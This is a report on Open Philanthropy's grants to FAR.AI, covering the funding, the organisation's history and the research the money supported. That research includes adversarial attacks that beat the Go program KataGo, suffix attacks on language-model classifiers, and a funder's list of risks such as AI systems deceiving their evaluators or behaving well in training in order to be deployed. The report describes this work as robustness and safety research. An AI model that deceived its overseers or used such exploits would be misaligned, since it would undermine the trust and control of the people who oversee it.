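# Open Philanthropy's grants to FAR.AI

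## The funder, the nonprofit and the money

FAR.AI is a nonprofit research organisation in Berkeley, California, that works on AI safety, the effort to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. It started in July 2022 as the Fund for Alignment Research. Alignment is the problem of building AI systems that try to do what their designers intended. Between October 2021 and September 2025, the grantmaker Open Philanthropy recommended at least 18 grants to FAR.AI or the project that preceded it, totalling about $59.4 million. One grant, from September 2025, makes up 48% of that sum. Most of the money was for a specific purpose, such as a research project, an office, a workshop series or grants to other researchers.

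Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving in late 2025. Most of the money it directs belongs to Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Open Philanthropy's staff investigate a possible grant and recommend it, and Good Ventures or another funder then pays. This is why its grant notices use the word "recommending". Open Philanthropy's *FAR AI — General Support (2022)* and Good Ventures' *FAR.AI — General Support (2024)*, on Good Ventures' website, both use this wording.

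Tax filings sometimes name a payer other than Good Ventures for Open Philanthropy's grants. Grantable's *Far Ai Inc*, a compilation of US tax filings, lists $14,420,253 to FAR.AI under 2025 from the National Philanthropic Trust, a charity that hosts donor-advised funds (accounts from which donors direct gifts to other charities). That is exactly the sum of two Open Philanthropy grants, one of $12,000,000 for regranting (money that FAR.AI passes on to researchers it selects) and one of $2,420,253 for communications. The two grants almost certainly went through such an account. The compilation lists only $676,180 from Good Ventures under the same year, so searching the tax data for Good Ventures alone would miss most of the money.

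### From engineers for hire to a research institute

The first grant predates FAR.AI's launch. In October 2021 Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $425,800 to Ethan Perez for salaries and equipment. Perez planned to hire four engineers to study misalignment in language models. Open Philanthropy calls the recipient the Fund for Alignment Research, while Good Ventures calls it the Language Model Safety Fund, presumably an earlier name for the same project.

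Four people led the Fund for Alignment Research when it was announced in July 2022. Perez had recently finished a PhD at New York University, Adam Gleave and Scott Emmons were doctoral students at UC Berkeley, and Claudia Shi was a doctoral student at Columbia. They had noticed that many academics and independent researchers wanted collaborators but had no institution to hire them through, and that talented people outside the field had no stepping stone into it. FAR.AI would recruit, train and manage engineers to work on other people's research. The founders called this "a technical team as a service" and contrasted it with the "operations as a service" of BERI, an older charity that mostly hired people at its partner labs' request.

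Engineers would get contracts of six to twelve months at $50 to $100 an hour. They would first work on the four founders' own agendas and on trial collaborations with Jacob Steinhardt's lab at Berkeley and David Krueger's at Cambridge. Researchers paid nothing. FAR.AI covered the cost from general support, which is money an organisation may spend on any of its work, and planned to charge heavy users at cost later. Open Philanthropy's first general support grant to FAR.AI dates from December 2022, five months after the launch, so unrestricted money from another source seems to have funded the free service at first.

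According to FAR.AI's disclosure page, *We are committed to transparency*, the organization was for most of 2022 a project of Players Philanthropy Fund, a charity that received donations on its behalf. It became a legal entity that October, when it incorporated as a nonprofit.

By December 2023 FAR.AI had largely dropped the service model. In *What’s New at FAR.AI* (2023) it described itself as a research "incubator and accelerator" that did most of its work in-house. It now chose the agendas itself, looking for ones too large for a single academic and of no interest to companies. FAR.AI had hinted at this change in its launch post, saying it would favour the agendas it found most promising if demand exceeded the team's capacity. Gleave was chief executive and Karl Berzins chief operating officer. The organisation had 11.5 full-time-equivalent staff, five of them technical, and had produced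 13 papers, including work on weaknesses in Go-playing AI.

Of the other founders, Perez became affiliated with the AI company Anthropic and continued to mentor researchers whose costs Open Philanthropy paid through FAR.AI. In late July 2026, the staff list, *Meet the people behind FAR.AI*, included Shi as an outside collaborator but did not include Perez or Emmons. Gleave still runs the organisation, with Berzins as president. The current slogan, *FAR.AI is an AI security research and adoption non-profit*, marks another shift, this time towards getting AI developers and governments to use the researchers' findings.

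### The grants

Most entries in the table below come from the grant pages of Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. Longterm Wiki, an online database that copies grant records, supplies several dates and rounds the two largest field-building grants of 2025, of $6,650,000 and $28,675,000, to $6.7 million and $29 million. (Field-building is work meant to bring more people into a research field and into contact with each other.)

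Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI — AI Interpretability Research* dates the $100,000 grant to March 2023, and Longterm Wiki's *FAR AI — AI Safety Regranting* dates the $12 million grant to June 2024. Open Philanthropy first listed $2,400,000 for the July 2024 research projects. Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI — AI Alignment Research Projects (July 2024)* records a revision to $680,000 in September 2025. The table uses the lower figure; using the original one would raise the total to $61.1 million.

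The list may also be missing a grant. Open Philanthropy described its 2023 workshop grant as following "our August 2023 support", but the list has no grant from that month. The closest is the general support grant from July, so the month could be a mistake.

Open Philanthropy's *FAR AI — AI Field Building* mentions FAR.Futures, FAR.AI's programme of events and outreach. FAR.Labs is FAR.AI's shared office in Berkeley.

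| Date | Amount | Term, where known | Purpose | Listed by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oct 2021 | $425,800 | – | Salaries and equipment, language model misalignment | Open Philanthropy |
| Aug 2022 | $463,693 | 18 months | Language model misalignment projects | Open Philanthropy |
| Dec 2022 | $625,000 | – | General support | Open Philanthropy |
| Dec 2022 | $49,500 | – | Inverse Scaling Prize, a research contest | Open Philanthropy |
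| Dec 2022 | $50,000 | – | Interpretability research | Open Philanthropy |
| Mar 2023 | $280,000 | – | FAR.Labs | Open Philanthropy |
| Mar 2023 | $100,000 | – | A more interpretable model architecture | Open Philanthropy |
| Jul 2023 | $460,000 | – | General support | Good Ventures |
| Sep 2023 | $166,500 | – | Alignment workshop | Open Philanthropy |
| Jan 2024 | $645,750 | – | Research projects mentored by Perez | Good Ventures |
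| Apr 2024 | $2,160,000 | 3 years | General support | Good Ventures |
| Apr 2024 | $1,700,000 | 3 years | FAR.Labs | Good Ventures |
| Apr 2024 | $1,800,000 | 2 years | FAR.Futures | Open Philanthropy |
| Jun 2024 | $12,000,000 | – | Regranting | Longterm Wiki |
| Jul 2024 | $680,000 | – | Research projects mentored by Perez | Longterm Wiki |
| Apr 2025 | $6,650,000 | – | Field-building | Longterm Wiki |
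| Apr 2025 | $2,420,253 | 2 years | Communications and outreach | Good Ventures |
| Sep 2025 | $28,675,000 | 3 years | Safety research and field-building | Longterm Wiki |
| **Total** | **$59,351,496** | | | |

The nine grants made before 2024 add up to $2.6 million, under 5% of the total, while the three made in 2025 add up to $37.7 million, or 64%.

### General support

Three of the grants were unrestricted, totaling $3,245,000, or about 5% of the total. Open Philanthropy gave very little explanation for any of them. For the $625,000 grant in December 2022, it wrote one sentence about the recipient, saying that FAR.AI "works to incubate and accelerate research agendas" to make AI systems more trustworthy and beneficial. For the $460,000 grant in July 2023, Good Ventures notes only that it follows earlier support and falls within the focus area of potential risks from advanced AI.

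Open Philanthropy described its $2,160,000 grant of April 2024 with the same sentence it had used in 2022, but filed it under a different programme, Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building. It filed that month's FAR.Labs and FAR.Futures grants there too. This suggests that by then it valued FAR.AI at least partly for bringing people into the field.

Unrestricted money matters more to a young organisation than the amount suggests, because it can pay for hires before any project has a sponsor. In December 2023 FAR.AI wanted up to five more technical staff within a year and had secured funding for one or two. It spent $8.6 million in 2024, according to a summary of its tax data in Longterm Wiki. Spread evenly over its term, the April 2024 general support grant from Open Philanthropy provides $720,000 a year, which would have covered about 8% of that spending. People outside FAR.AI can't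 tell which salaries or papers the grant paid for.

### The grant of September 2025

By far the largest grant provides $28,675,000 over three years for more researchers, fellowships and a governance team. That is about $9.6 million a year, more than FAR.AI spent in all of 2024.

FAR.AI set out its plans in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (January 2026) and credited them to all its funders together. It would grow from 15 researchers to more than 30 over the next year. A new technical governance division would work with policymakers in Britain, the United States and the European Union on ways to verify AI developers' safety claims. New programmes would support at least 20 fellows a year, and the Alignment Workshop series would grow from two events a year to three and reach Asia and the Global South. FAR.AI also aims for "3-5 major technical breakthroughs" by 2028,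 but it did not define a breakthrough, so the target will be hard to check.

Hiring was behind schedule at the halfway point. The staff list of late July 2026 has 43 names, with 20 under technical staff, including a head of engineering and a research project manager. If the starting figure of 15 counted the same kinds of post, the team had grown by a third in about six months and needed at least ten more people in the next six. FAR.AI was still recruiting in August 2026, when its online job advertisement *Research Scientist* described the organisation as "rapidly growing".

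The governance division is harder to identify from the staff list. One person is listed as a technical policy researcher. Others may share the work under different titles, but one named post is a small start for a team meant to deal with three jurisdictions. The list also includes no fellows, though organisations often leave them off their staff pages.

FAR.AI's events followed its January plan most closely. *From Discovery to Deployment*, a FAR.AI newsletter, listed the three promised Alignment Workshops, scheduled for London in March, Seoul in July and the San Francisco Bay Area in the winter. The Seoul meeting drew nearly 200 people, according to *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026). At the end of July FAR.AI also opened a Singapore office that was not in the January plan. It was FAR.AI's first office outside the United States, according to *FAR.AI Establishes First International Office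 in Singapore* (2026).

### Why Open Philanthropy funds technical safety work

The grant notices are only a sentence or two each, so readers have to look elsewhere for the funder's reasons. The fullest statement from the period of the first grants is Open Philanthropy's *Request for proposals for projects in AI alignment*, which closed to applications in January 2022. Nick Beckstead and Asya Bergal wrote its section on risk and warned that their views might not represent the whole organisation.

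Their argument starts from the claim that AI systems could plausibly do the vast majority of productive labour more cheaply than people later this century. Some of those systems, more capable than humans, might acquire goals that nobody intended and seek power to pursue them, until people had lost most or all influence over the future. Building powerful systems whose goals one can be sure of may be technically hard. If it is also slower or more expensive, companies and armed forces will have a reason to deploy systems without that assurance. Research that makes safe systems easier to build is therefore valuable whatever their developers' intentions.

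Beckstead and Bergal then asked how training a large neural network on human feedback could go wrong, and gave four answers:

- The system's behaviour may be too complex for people to judge, so that they reward the wrong things.
- A system with a good model of its evaluators may learn to deceive them.
- A system may behave well in training and then, in unfamiliar conditions, competently pursue some other goal.
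- A system may behave well in training on purpose, in order to be deployed.

The call offered up to $1 million over two years for work on measuring risks, improving human feedback, interpretability (explaining a network's behaviour from its internal workings) and making AI truthful. It required a progress report every six months, but the notices for the FAR.AI grants don't mention this requirement.

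FAR.AI's early project grants fit this scheme well, since they concern misaligned language models and interpretability. Adversarial robustness, a main line of FAR.AI's own research, fits less well because it is not one of the four directions. The term means how well an AI system performs when an opponent is searching for its weaknesses. In a 2025 call, Open Philanthropy widened its scope to 21 research areas and admitted that its choice of areas leaned towards those its grant evaluators already knew.

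This explains why a donor with Open Philanthropy's beliefs would pay for safety research, but not why it chose FAR.AI over other groups or why $28.7 million was the right amount. Open Philanthropy does not give those reasons in its grant notices.

### How far FAR.AI depends on one funder

FAR.AI presented its 2025 fundraising as a success in diversifying its funders. In January 2026, it announced more than $30 million in commitments from "a diverse group of leading organizations" and named five principal supporters: Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, and the AI Safety Fund. The announcement gives no amount for any of them.

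Open Philanthropy supplied nearly all the money. Its three grants of 2025 add up to $37.7 million, which alone exceeds the headline figure. FAR.AI may have counted everything and rounded down a long way, but more likely it counted the September grant and left out the April ones. That would leave little more than $1.3 million for the other four supporters and put Open Philanthropy's share at around 95%.

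The only other 2025 contribution with a public figure came from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes money from the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. It gave $200,000 outright plus $719,000 in matching pledge funding, according to Longterm Wiki. That is about 2% of what Open Philanthropy recommended that year.

The named supporters also overlap. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists Schmidt Sciences and Tallinn among the backers of the AI Safety Fund, along with Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Schmidt Sciences also supports FAR.AI's research through a fellowship for Gleave's project on finding hidden behaviours in AI models. FAR.AI announced the fellowship in *Adam Gleave Named Schmidt Sciences AI2050 Early Career Fellow*.

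The dependence is recent. FAR.AI had revenue of $8.1 million in 2023, according to Kindora's *FAR AI INC*, another compilation of tax filings. That figure needs some caution, because the same page reports a programme expense ratio of 7,713%. Open Philanthropy's grants that year came to $1.0 million, or 12% of revenue. Most of the money came from elsewhere, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund is the most likely main source. Longterm Wiki lists three general support grants to FAR.AI in 2023, of $2 million, $1.1 million and $464,000. The list omits the funder's name, but the titles follow that fund's usual pattern and none of the three grants matches an Open Philanthropy grant in both date and amount. If the attribution is right, Tallinn's money came to more than three times Open Philanthropy's that year.

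The position reversed in 2024, when Open Philanthropy's grants totaled $19.0 million, or 78% of FAR.AI's $24.3 million in revenue. The comparison is rough because tax returns may record a grant in a different year from its announcement. It also overstates Open Philanthropy's role in FAR.AI's own work, since $12 million of the grant money was for other researchers. Excluding that $12 million from both grants and revenue lowers the share to about 57%.

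There is a reasonable case for relying on one big donor. A three-year commitment lets FAR.AI offer researchers stable jobs and lets its leaders spend much less time fundraising. It also raises less of a conflict of interest than commercial income, because Open Philanthropy sells no AI models. FAR.AI tests the models of leading AI developers and publishes safety rankings of them, and those developers are also the obvious customers for its expertise. It does sell them consulting, at rates meant to avoid subsidising private companies and under what it calls "strict independence safeguards".

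FAR.AI itself made the opposite case in January 2026, arguing that diversified funding protects its research independence and helps it to "weather funding environment changes". An organisation that gets most of its income from one grantmaker has a strong incentive to choose projects that the grantmaker will like, even if nobody asks it to. Open Philanthropy has admitted that its research areas track what its evaluators are familiar with, so FAR.AI and every other group that relies on its funding can end up neglecting the topics those evaluators overlook.

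The larger danger is probably that the funding stops suddenly. FAR.AI had accumulated $22.5 million by the end of 2024, equal to more than two years of spending at the 2024 rate, although some of it was presumably regranting money that it could not use for salaries. Since then it has relied on a grant that runs out around September 2028 to hire staff. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's whole contribution for 2025 would replace about five weeks of that grant.

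## Research on weaknesses in Go-playing AI

Between 2022 and 2024, researchers at FAR.AI and several universities found ways to beat AI systems that play the board game Go far better than any human. None of Open Philanthropy's 18 grants to FAR.AI has Go or adversarial robustness as its stated purpose, so any of its money that funded this research almost certainly came through general support.

General support from Open Philanthropy can't have paid for the original discovery, because the first paper appeared in November 2022, a month before the first general support grant. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) acknowledges one outside funder, the Eric and Wendy Schmidt Center at the Broad Institute, and only for supporting Tony Wang of MIT. It names no source for FAR.AI's staff costs or for the computing. Open Philanthropy had already made Adam Gleave,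 who managed the project, one of its 2022 AI Fellows. The fellowship was for doctoral research that included how AI systems cope with situations unlike those in their training, and it may have covered some of his time on the project.

The link to Open Philanthropy is clearer for the follow-up paper, *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean et al., 2024). According to the paper, FAR.AI employed three of the five authors and supported them from its unrestricted funds, while Canadian research funders and a Lightspeed grant supported the other two. Open Philanthropy had given FAR.AI about $1.1 million in general support by the end of 2023, so it probably paid for part of this work. The Survival and Flourishing Fund had probably given FAR.AI more.

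### Training an opponent for KataGo

Go players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, usually 19 by 19, and try to surround more of the board than their opponent. A player captures a connected group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. The researchers targeted KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which David Wu released in 2019.

KataGo chooses moves with a neural network and a tree search. The network takes in a board position and outputs a probability for each possible next move and an estimated chance of winning. The search uses both outputs to follow a promising line of moves until it reaches a new position, evaluates that position with the network, and updates its estimates for the moves that led there. Each pass is called a visit, and the number of visits measures how much KataGo searches. With no search it plays about as well as a top-100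 European player, and with 4,096 visits per move it is much stronger than the best humans.

KataGo learned by playing against itself. After each batch of games, training adjusted the network to predict the moves its search had favoured and the eventual winner. There was some reason to expect self-play to produce a robust player, because every opponent tries to win and idealised versions of the method provably converge on a strategy that nobody can exploit.

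Wang and colleagues tested that expectation by training an adversarial policy, a player that beats one particular AI system by exploiting its mistakes without playing well in general. They started from a network with random weights and KataGo's training method, and made three changes:

- The adversary played against a frozen copy of KataGo, the "victim", and learned only from its own side of each game. The aim was to exploit KataGo, and training on KataGo's moves would have taught the adversary to imitate it.
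- On the victim's turns, the adversary's search drew moves from KataGo's own network. Search in ordinary self-play assumes that the opponent thinks the same way, which would have been wrong here. The cheap version of this search ignored the fact that KataGo also searches. A more exact version simulated KataGo's search too, but multiplied the cost by the number of visits.
- The victims got stronger over time. A random network loses nearly every game against a strong player and has little to learn from, so training began with an early version of KataGo. Whenever the adversary's win rate passed a threshold, the researchers switched to a later version or gave the victim more search.

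The researchers could run KataGo's network on any position but could not read its weights. During a game the adversary could only place stones or pass, like any player.

### The passing trick and the cyclic attack

The first adversary won by getting KataGo to pass too early. A game of Go ends when both players pass in turn, and the computer rules that KataGo used then score the board as it stands. The adversary secured one corner and scattered stones through the area that KataGo controlled. When KataGo passed, the adversary passed too, and the scattered stones stopped KataGo from scoring most of its territory. The adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, and its training used 0.13% as much computing power as KataGo's.

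This can look like a technicality, since human players would normally agree that the scattered stones were dead and remove them. The researchers also fixed it easily, by stopping KataGo from passing until passing could no longer change the result. The fix barely affected KataGo's strength, and the adversary then lost all 1,000 test games.

The researchers repeated the training against the repaired KataGo and found a much more serious attack. The new adversary gets KataGo to build a large group of stones in a ring around a small group of the adversary's stones, then surrounds and captures the ring. A human can defend easily by capturing the small group inside first. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it loses the ring.

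This cyclic attack also worked on the original KataGo, winning 97.3% of 1,000 games at 4,096 visits per move. At 10 million visits it won 72% of 50 games, though with so few games the true rate could be anywhere from just under 60% to the low 80s. That much search takes over an hour per move on good consumer hardware, so extra search is not a practical defence. Training the adversary took 2,223 GPU-days, which the researchers put at about 14% of KataGo's training compute. Tseng and colleagues later gave a higher estimate of KataGo's training compute, which lowers the share to 10%.

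The result is an exploit because a weak player beat a very strong one. The adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and professionals beat amateurs, but amateurs beat the adversary. These results are non-transitive, as in rock-paper-scissors, so the players can't be ranked on a single scale of skill. A program's record against strong opponents is therefore a poor guide to how it will do against an opponent that has studied its mistakes. Without the games against amateurs, the researchers could not have ruled out that they had just trained a better Go program.

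People can also use the attack. Kellin Pelrine, a member of the team and a Go expert, learned it from the adversary's game records and, without computer help, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. Pelrine also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, which would normally make a professional unbeatable. Other players used the attack against the programs ELF OpenGo, FineArt, Leela Zero and Sai. The adversary did less well against other programs, winning 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo.

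Humans have much more trouble beating KataGo at normal Go. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, won a match against it 2–1, according to the Chinese news site 观察者网, in *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026). Shin started with a two-stone advantage and won the deciding game by avoiding fights and building solid territory. Few observers had expected him to win even with that handicap. Pelrine faced an older version of KataGo, but won while giving it nine stones.

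### Attempts to fix KataGo

KataGo's developers responded within weeks. From mid-December 2022, they started 0.08% of its self-play games from positions where a cyclic attack was under way, and later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. This worked against the original adversary. A KataGo network from May 2023 beat it in 94.1% of 2,000 games without search, according to the project website, *Adversarial policies in Go*. But after Wang and colleagues trained the adversary for another 1,155 GPU-days against the improved KataGo, the adversary won 47% of 400 games at 4,096 visits.

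Tseng and colleagues then tested three straightforward defences to see whether any would work. They wanted a program that doesn't make mistakes a human could easily correct, and that an adversary trained with little compute can't reliably beat.

The first defence was KataGo's own counter-training on hand-made positions, which by then had run for much longer. For the second, the researchers repeated a cycle nine times: they trained KataGo on games against the latest adversary mixed with ordinary self-play, then trained the adversary to beat the new KataGo. For the third, they built a new Go program around a vision transformer, a network design that can relate distant parts of the board directly. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, and its developer had suggested that this might explain why it misjudges large rings.

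All three defences failed against newly trained adversaries. Compute in the table means the attacker's total training compute as a share of the defender's.

| Defence | Attack | Defender's visits per move | Attacker's win rate | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-made positions, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| Hand-made positions, December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| Hand-made positions, December 2023 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
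| Hand-made positions, May 2024 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| Hand-made positions, May 2024 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds | Cyclic, final adversary of the series | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| Nine rounds | Cyclic, final adversary of the series | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Nine rounds | Cyclic, separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Nine rounds | Cyclic, separately trained adversary | 4,096 | 4% | 5% |
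| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

The "gift" attack was new. KataGo needlessly gives away two stones in a position where it could apparently take one back, but a rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the recapture. The rule almost never affects the right move, and similar shapes are usually harmless in real games. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, FAR.AI's summary of the follow-up, KataGo's developer guessed that the network had therefore failed to learn the exception. The blind spot is only two or three moves deep, so it is easier to fix with more search than the cyclic weakness is.

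The defences mostly stopped old attacks from working. In the arms race, each new KataGo soon won more than 95% of games at 256 visits against the adversary it had trained against. New attacks were also less effective against a defender that searched heavily. The separately trained adversary that won 81% of games at 512 visits rarely won at 4,096, whereas the original attack had won 97% at 4,096 visits against an undefended KataGo. However, the arms race somewhat weakened KataGo's ordinary play, and the final version lost 66% of games to the version it had started from.

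The defender's compute total includes all of KataGo's original training, which makes the compute needed for attacks look small by comparison. By the researchers' estimates, the nine rounds added about 6,600 GPU-days to the 21,700 that KataGo had already used. The separately trained adversary took 1,401 GPU-days, or about 21% of what the defence added. For the vision transformer, the adversary's total overstates the compute needed for the attack because it includes 2,223 GPU-days of training inherited from the original attack. Adapting the adversary took only about 410 more, compared with 563 for the transformer itself.

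A group at Academia Sinica in Taiwan got a more encouraging result by mixing the two network designs. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) reported that their mixed network cut the probability of a successful attack from 70.44% to 23.91%. They used 24 games supplied by Wang's team, so they tested resistance to a known attack. An improved version of KataGo also passed that kind of test, but then lost to adversaries trained specifically against it.

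### What Go shows about other AI systems

Tseng and colleagues argue that Go programs should be unusually easy to make robust. The programs play far better than humans, while many other AI systems struggle to match human performance. An attacker has a limited choice of legal moves. Because one side's gain in Go is the other's loss, playing well and resisting attack should be the same goal. They conclude that if researchers still can't secure a Go program, securing AI systems in open-ended real-world uses will probably be harder.

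I̶t is a good argument against complacency, but it depends on why KataGo fails.

The vision transformer experiment made network design an unlikely cause. Tseng and colleagues describe the two main remaining candidates as AlphaZero-style training (the self-play method that KataGo uses) and deep learning in general. Language models should share the fault if it comes from deep learning, but a fault in self-play would be less relevant to them because they learn mostly from text that people wrote.

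KataGo's developer favours the explanation that rings are rare in self-play, so KataGo has too little data to learn them, and what it learns from other fights between large groups doesn't carry over well enough. There are also a huge number of ring positions, which vary in the size of the ring, what is inside it and how much room each group has. Any one adversary finds and exploits only one or two flaws, leaving the rest undiscovered. This is consistent with the arms race, in which KataGo still evaluated other rings incorrectly after nine rounds of fixes. Language models also receive inputs unlike anything in their training, so something similar could happen to them, but the Go experiments can't show how often it would happen or how expensive a fix would be.

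Wang and colleagues acknowledged that Go programs might be unusually vulnerable, and that with much more adversarial training, exploiting KataGo could plausibly take too much computation to be practical. In the early counter-training, fewer than one game in a thousand was adversarial. Similar attacks may also be harder to develop against language models. The cyclic adversaries each trained for years of GPU time against frozen copies of their victims, whereas a company that runs a language model can watch for suspicious use and update the model. That protection has limits, since Pelrine beat a stranger's bot using a strategy learned from games against a different copy of KataGo.

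The Go research shows that superhuman skill does not automatically make an AI robust, but experiments on language models are much better evidence of how hard those models are to secure.

### Robustness in language models

FAR.AI was already planning such experiments in *2023 Alignment Research Updates* (2023), which proposed a "science of robustness" and compared AI developers unfavourably with civil engineers, who can calculate how much stress a bridge component will bear. FAR.AI wanted to know whether the gap between models' capabilities and their resistance to attack would close, stay the same or widen as models grew.

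Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) addressed that question in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* by testing two families of language models, with 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). Most of the tests were classification tasks, such as deciding whether an email was spam or a film review was positive. The attacks added a short string of text to an input that a model had classified correctly, and succeeded if the model then misclassified it. The acknowledgements list only one funder, a Canadian research council that supported Nikolaus Howe. Most of his co-authors worked at FAR.AI, so Open Philanthropy's general support for FAR.AI may have paid for this study too.

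Making a model larger did not reliably protect it from attack. On film reviews, one attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest model but less than 20% of the time against a model with 12 billion parameters. On spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters did worse than one with 124 million. Adversarial training, which adds successful attacks to the training data, worked much better. On several tasks, it cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20% in five rounds. Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given level of robustness but used more computing power.

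The researchers then compared the compute needed for attack and defence. Suppose a defender uses an amount *D* on adversarial training and an attacker needs an amount *A* to succeed 2% of the time. *A* grows roughly in proportion to *D* raised to the power *s*, where *s* is the slope of the line when the two are plotted on logarithmic axes. If the slope were 1, an attacker would have to double their compute whenever the defender did. Howe and colleagues found slopes below 1 at every model size. With a slope of 0.5, an attacker would need only about 1.4 times as much compute when the defender doubled theirs.

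Attackers had the advantage, as in Go, but it shrank as models grew larger. If that trend continues, attacking a large enough model will eventually take more compute than defending it. This prediction extrapolates from models that are small by current standards, and mostly from classifiers. It also assumes that attackers stick to methods the defender has prepared for. Training models against attack text at the end of the input did not reliably protect any of them when the researchers moved that text to the start.

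Training attackers and defenders against each other, which fell short in Go, has produced better results in more recent work on language models. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) reports that training the two together made attacks adapted to the defender much less successful, though some still succeeded. In *GPT-Red* (2026), defenders trained in a similar way became steadily more robust on tests not used in training. Some attackers in that study settled on a narrow range of strategies, much as KataGo's adversaries did, which could leave other weaknesses unexplored.

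FAR.AI has since tested the safeguards of commercial language models, and it says its research, including this line of work, has influenced safety practices at major AI companies.

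## Grants for language model and interpretability research

Seven of Open Philanthropy's grants to FAR.AI were for a particular line of language model or interpretability research. Together they come to $2.4 million, about 4% of the total. Four supported projects by Ethan Perez or researchers Perez mentored, one paid for a research contest, and two supported work with Alex Tamkin, an interpretability researcher then at Stanford University. Papers are easier to match to these grants than to general support grants, although authors usually thank the funder without naming the grant.

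### Learning from written feedback

The clearest result of Perez's first two grants, from October 2021 and August 2022, is a way to train language models on written comments. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (Scheurer, Campos and colleagues, 2023) describes the method. In the paper, Jérémy Scheurer and Jun Shern Chan, who both listed FAR.AI as an affiliation, thank Open Philanthropy for funding that made the research possible. They don't name a grant, but the money very likely came from these two grants, since Perez was the senior author and the paper's subject fits them.

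Developers often train chatbots on comparisons, in which a person sees two answers and picks the better one. The choice carries little information because it doesn't tell the model what was wrong with the other answer. Scheurer and colleagues wanted models to learn from an explanation, and tested the idea on summaries of Reddit posts:

1. A version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions summarised a post.
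2. A paid annotator described the summary's most important shortcoming in a sentence or so.
3. The model wrote five new versions in response to the feedback.
4. The model then answered five differently worded yes-or-no questions about whether each version was an improvement. The researchers kept the version with the highest average probability of "yes".
5. They trained the largest GPT-3 model to produce the chosen summaries when given only the posts.

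The method requires a model that can already act on feedback. In a preliminary test, the researchers asked models to remove specific offensive words from a sentence. The largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion parameters, got the sentence exactly right 38.5% of the time, compared with 8.2% for the next largest, with 6.7 billion.

In the main experiment, human evaluators compared the models' summaries of 698 new posts with the annotators' summaries. They preferred the summaries from the model trained on 5,000 improved summaries 31.3% of the time, compared with 28.9% for a model trained on 5,000 of the annotators' own summaries and 22.5% for the instruction-following model that wrote the first drafts. Each figure has a standard error of about 1.7 percentage points, so the difference between the top two models could easily be due to chance.

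Ordinary comparisons were more useful than written feedback. The researchers trained a separate model on comparisons and used it to pick the best of 64 summaries by the instruction-following model. The chosen summaries beat those of every model trained on summaries alone. When the 64 summaries came from the feedback-trained model instead, the chosen ones did better still, beating the human summaries 50.8% of the time. Written feedback seems to add something to comparisons, but it's a weak substitute for them.

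Feedback also contributed less to the improved summaries than one might expect. Without it, evaluators still preferred the model's second attempt to its first in 59.4% of cases. Feedback raised this to 63.9%, and choosing the best of five attempts raised it to 69.1%. About half of the total improvement over an even split came from asking the model to try again.

According to FAR.AI's *2023 Alignment Research Updates*, the method needs only 100 samples of feedback to train a model to summarise. An earlier version of the study supported that, but in the larger experiment a model trained on 100 samples did worse than the one that wrote the first drafts. Scheurer and colleagues suspect the quality of the feedback explains the difference. They had written the earlier comments themselves, often spelling out what a better summary should include, while the hired annotators' comments varied much more.

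Later work has made human comments less necessary. As Scheurer and colleagues note, researchers at Anthropic trained a chatbot with this method on feedback from a language model. A team at FAR.AI also adapted the idea to robotics, using an image-captioning model to turn verbal descriptions into rewards based on a robot's camera images.

### The mentoring grants of 2024

By 2024 Perez was mentoring independent researchers, and Open Philanthropy made two grants that year to cover their research expenses. It first listed the July grant at $2,400,000, which would have made it by far its largest grant for Perez's work, but later revised the amount down by 72%.

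Open Philanthropy has not published a reason for the cut, and the copy of its record in Longterm Wiki shows only that the amount changed. The researchers may have spent less than planned, or another funder or organisation may have taken over the costs. Open Philanthropy is unlikely to have lost confidence in FAR.AI, because it recommended the $28.7 million grant in September 2025, the same month as the cut.

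The notices for the two grants don't name any researchers, projects or papers, so this $1.3 million is harder to assess than Perez's earlier grants, even though the sum is larger and the work more recent.

### The Inverse Scaling Prize

Perez and a team mostly from New York University ran the Inverse Scaling Prize on FAR.AI's behalf from June to October 2022. It offered up to $250,000 for tasks on which larger language models do worse than smaller ones: a grand prize of $100,000, up to five second prizes of $20,000 and up to ten third prizes of $5,000.

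The prize money was supposed to come from the Future Fund, according to *Announcing The Inverse Scaling Prize*, a notice on the Association for Computational Linguistics website. The Future Fund was the charitable fund of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which went bankrupt two weeks after the contest closed. Open Philanthropy recommended its $49,500 grant the following month, presumably to replace the lost money. The organisers awarded eleven third prizes and no larger prizes. At the advertised $5,000 each, these would total $55,000, of which the grant would have covered 90%.

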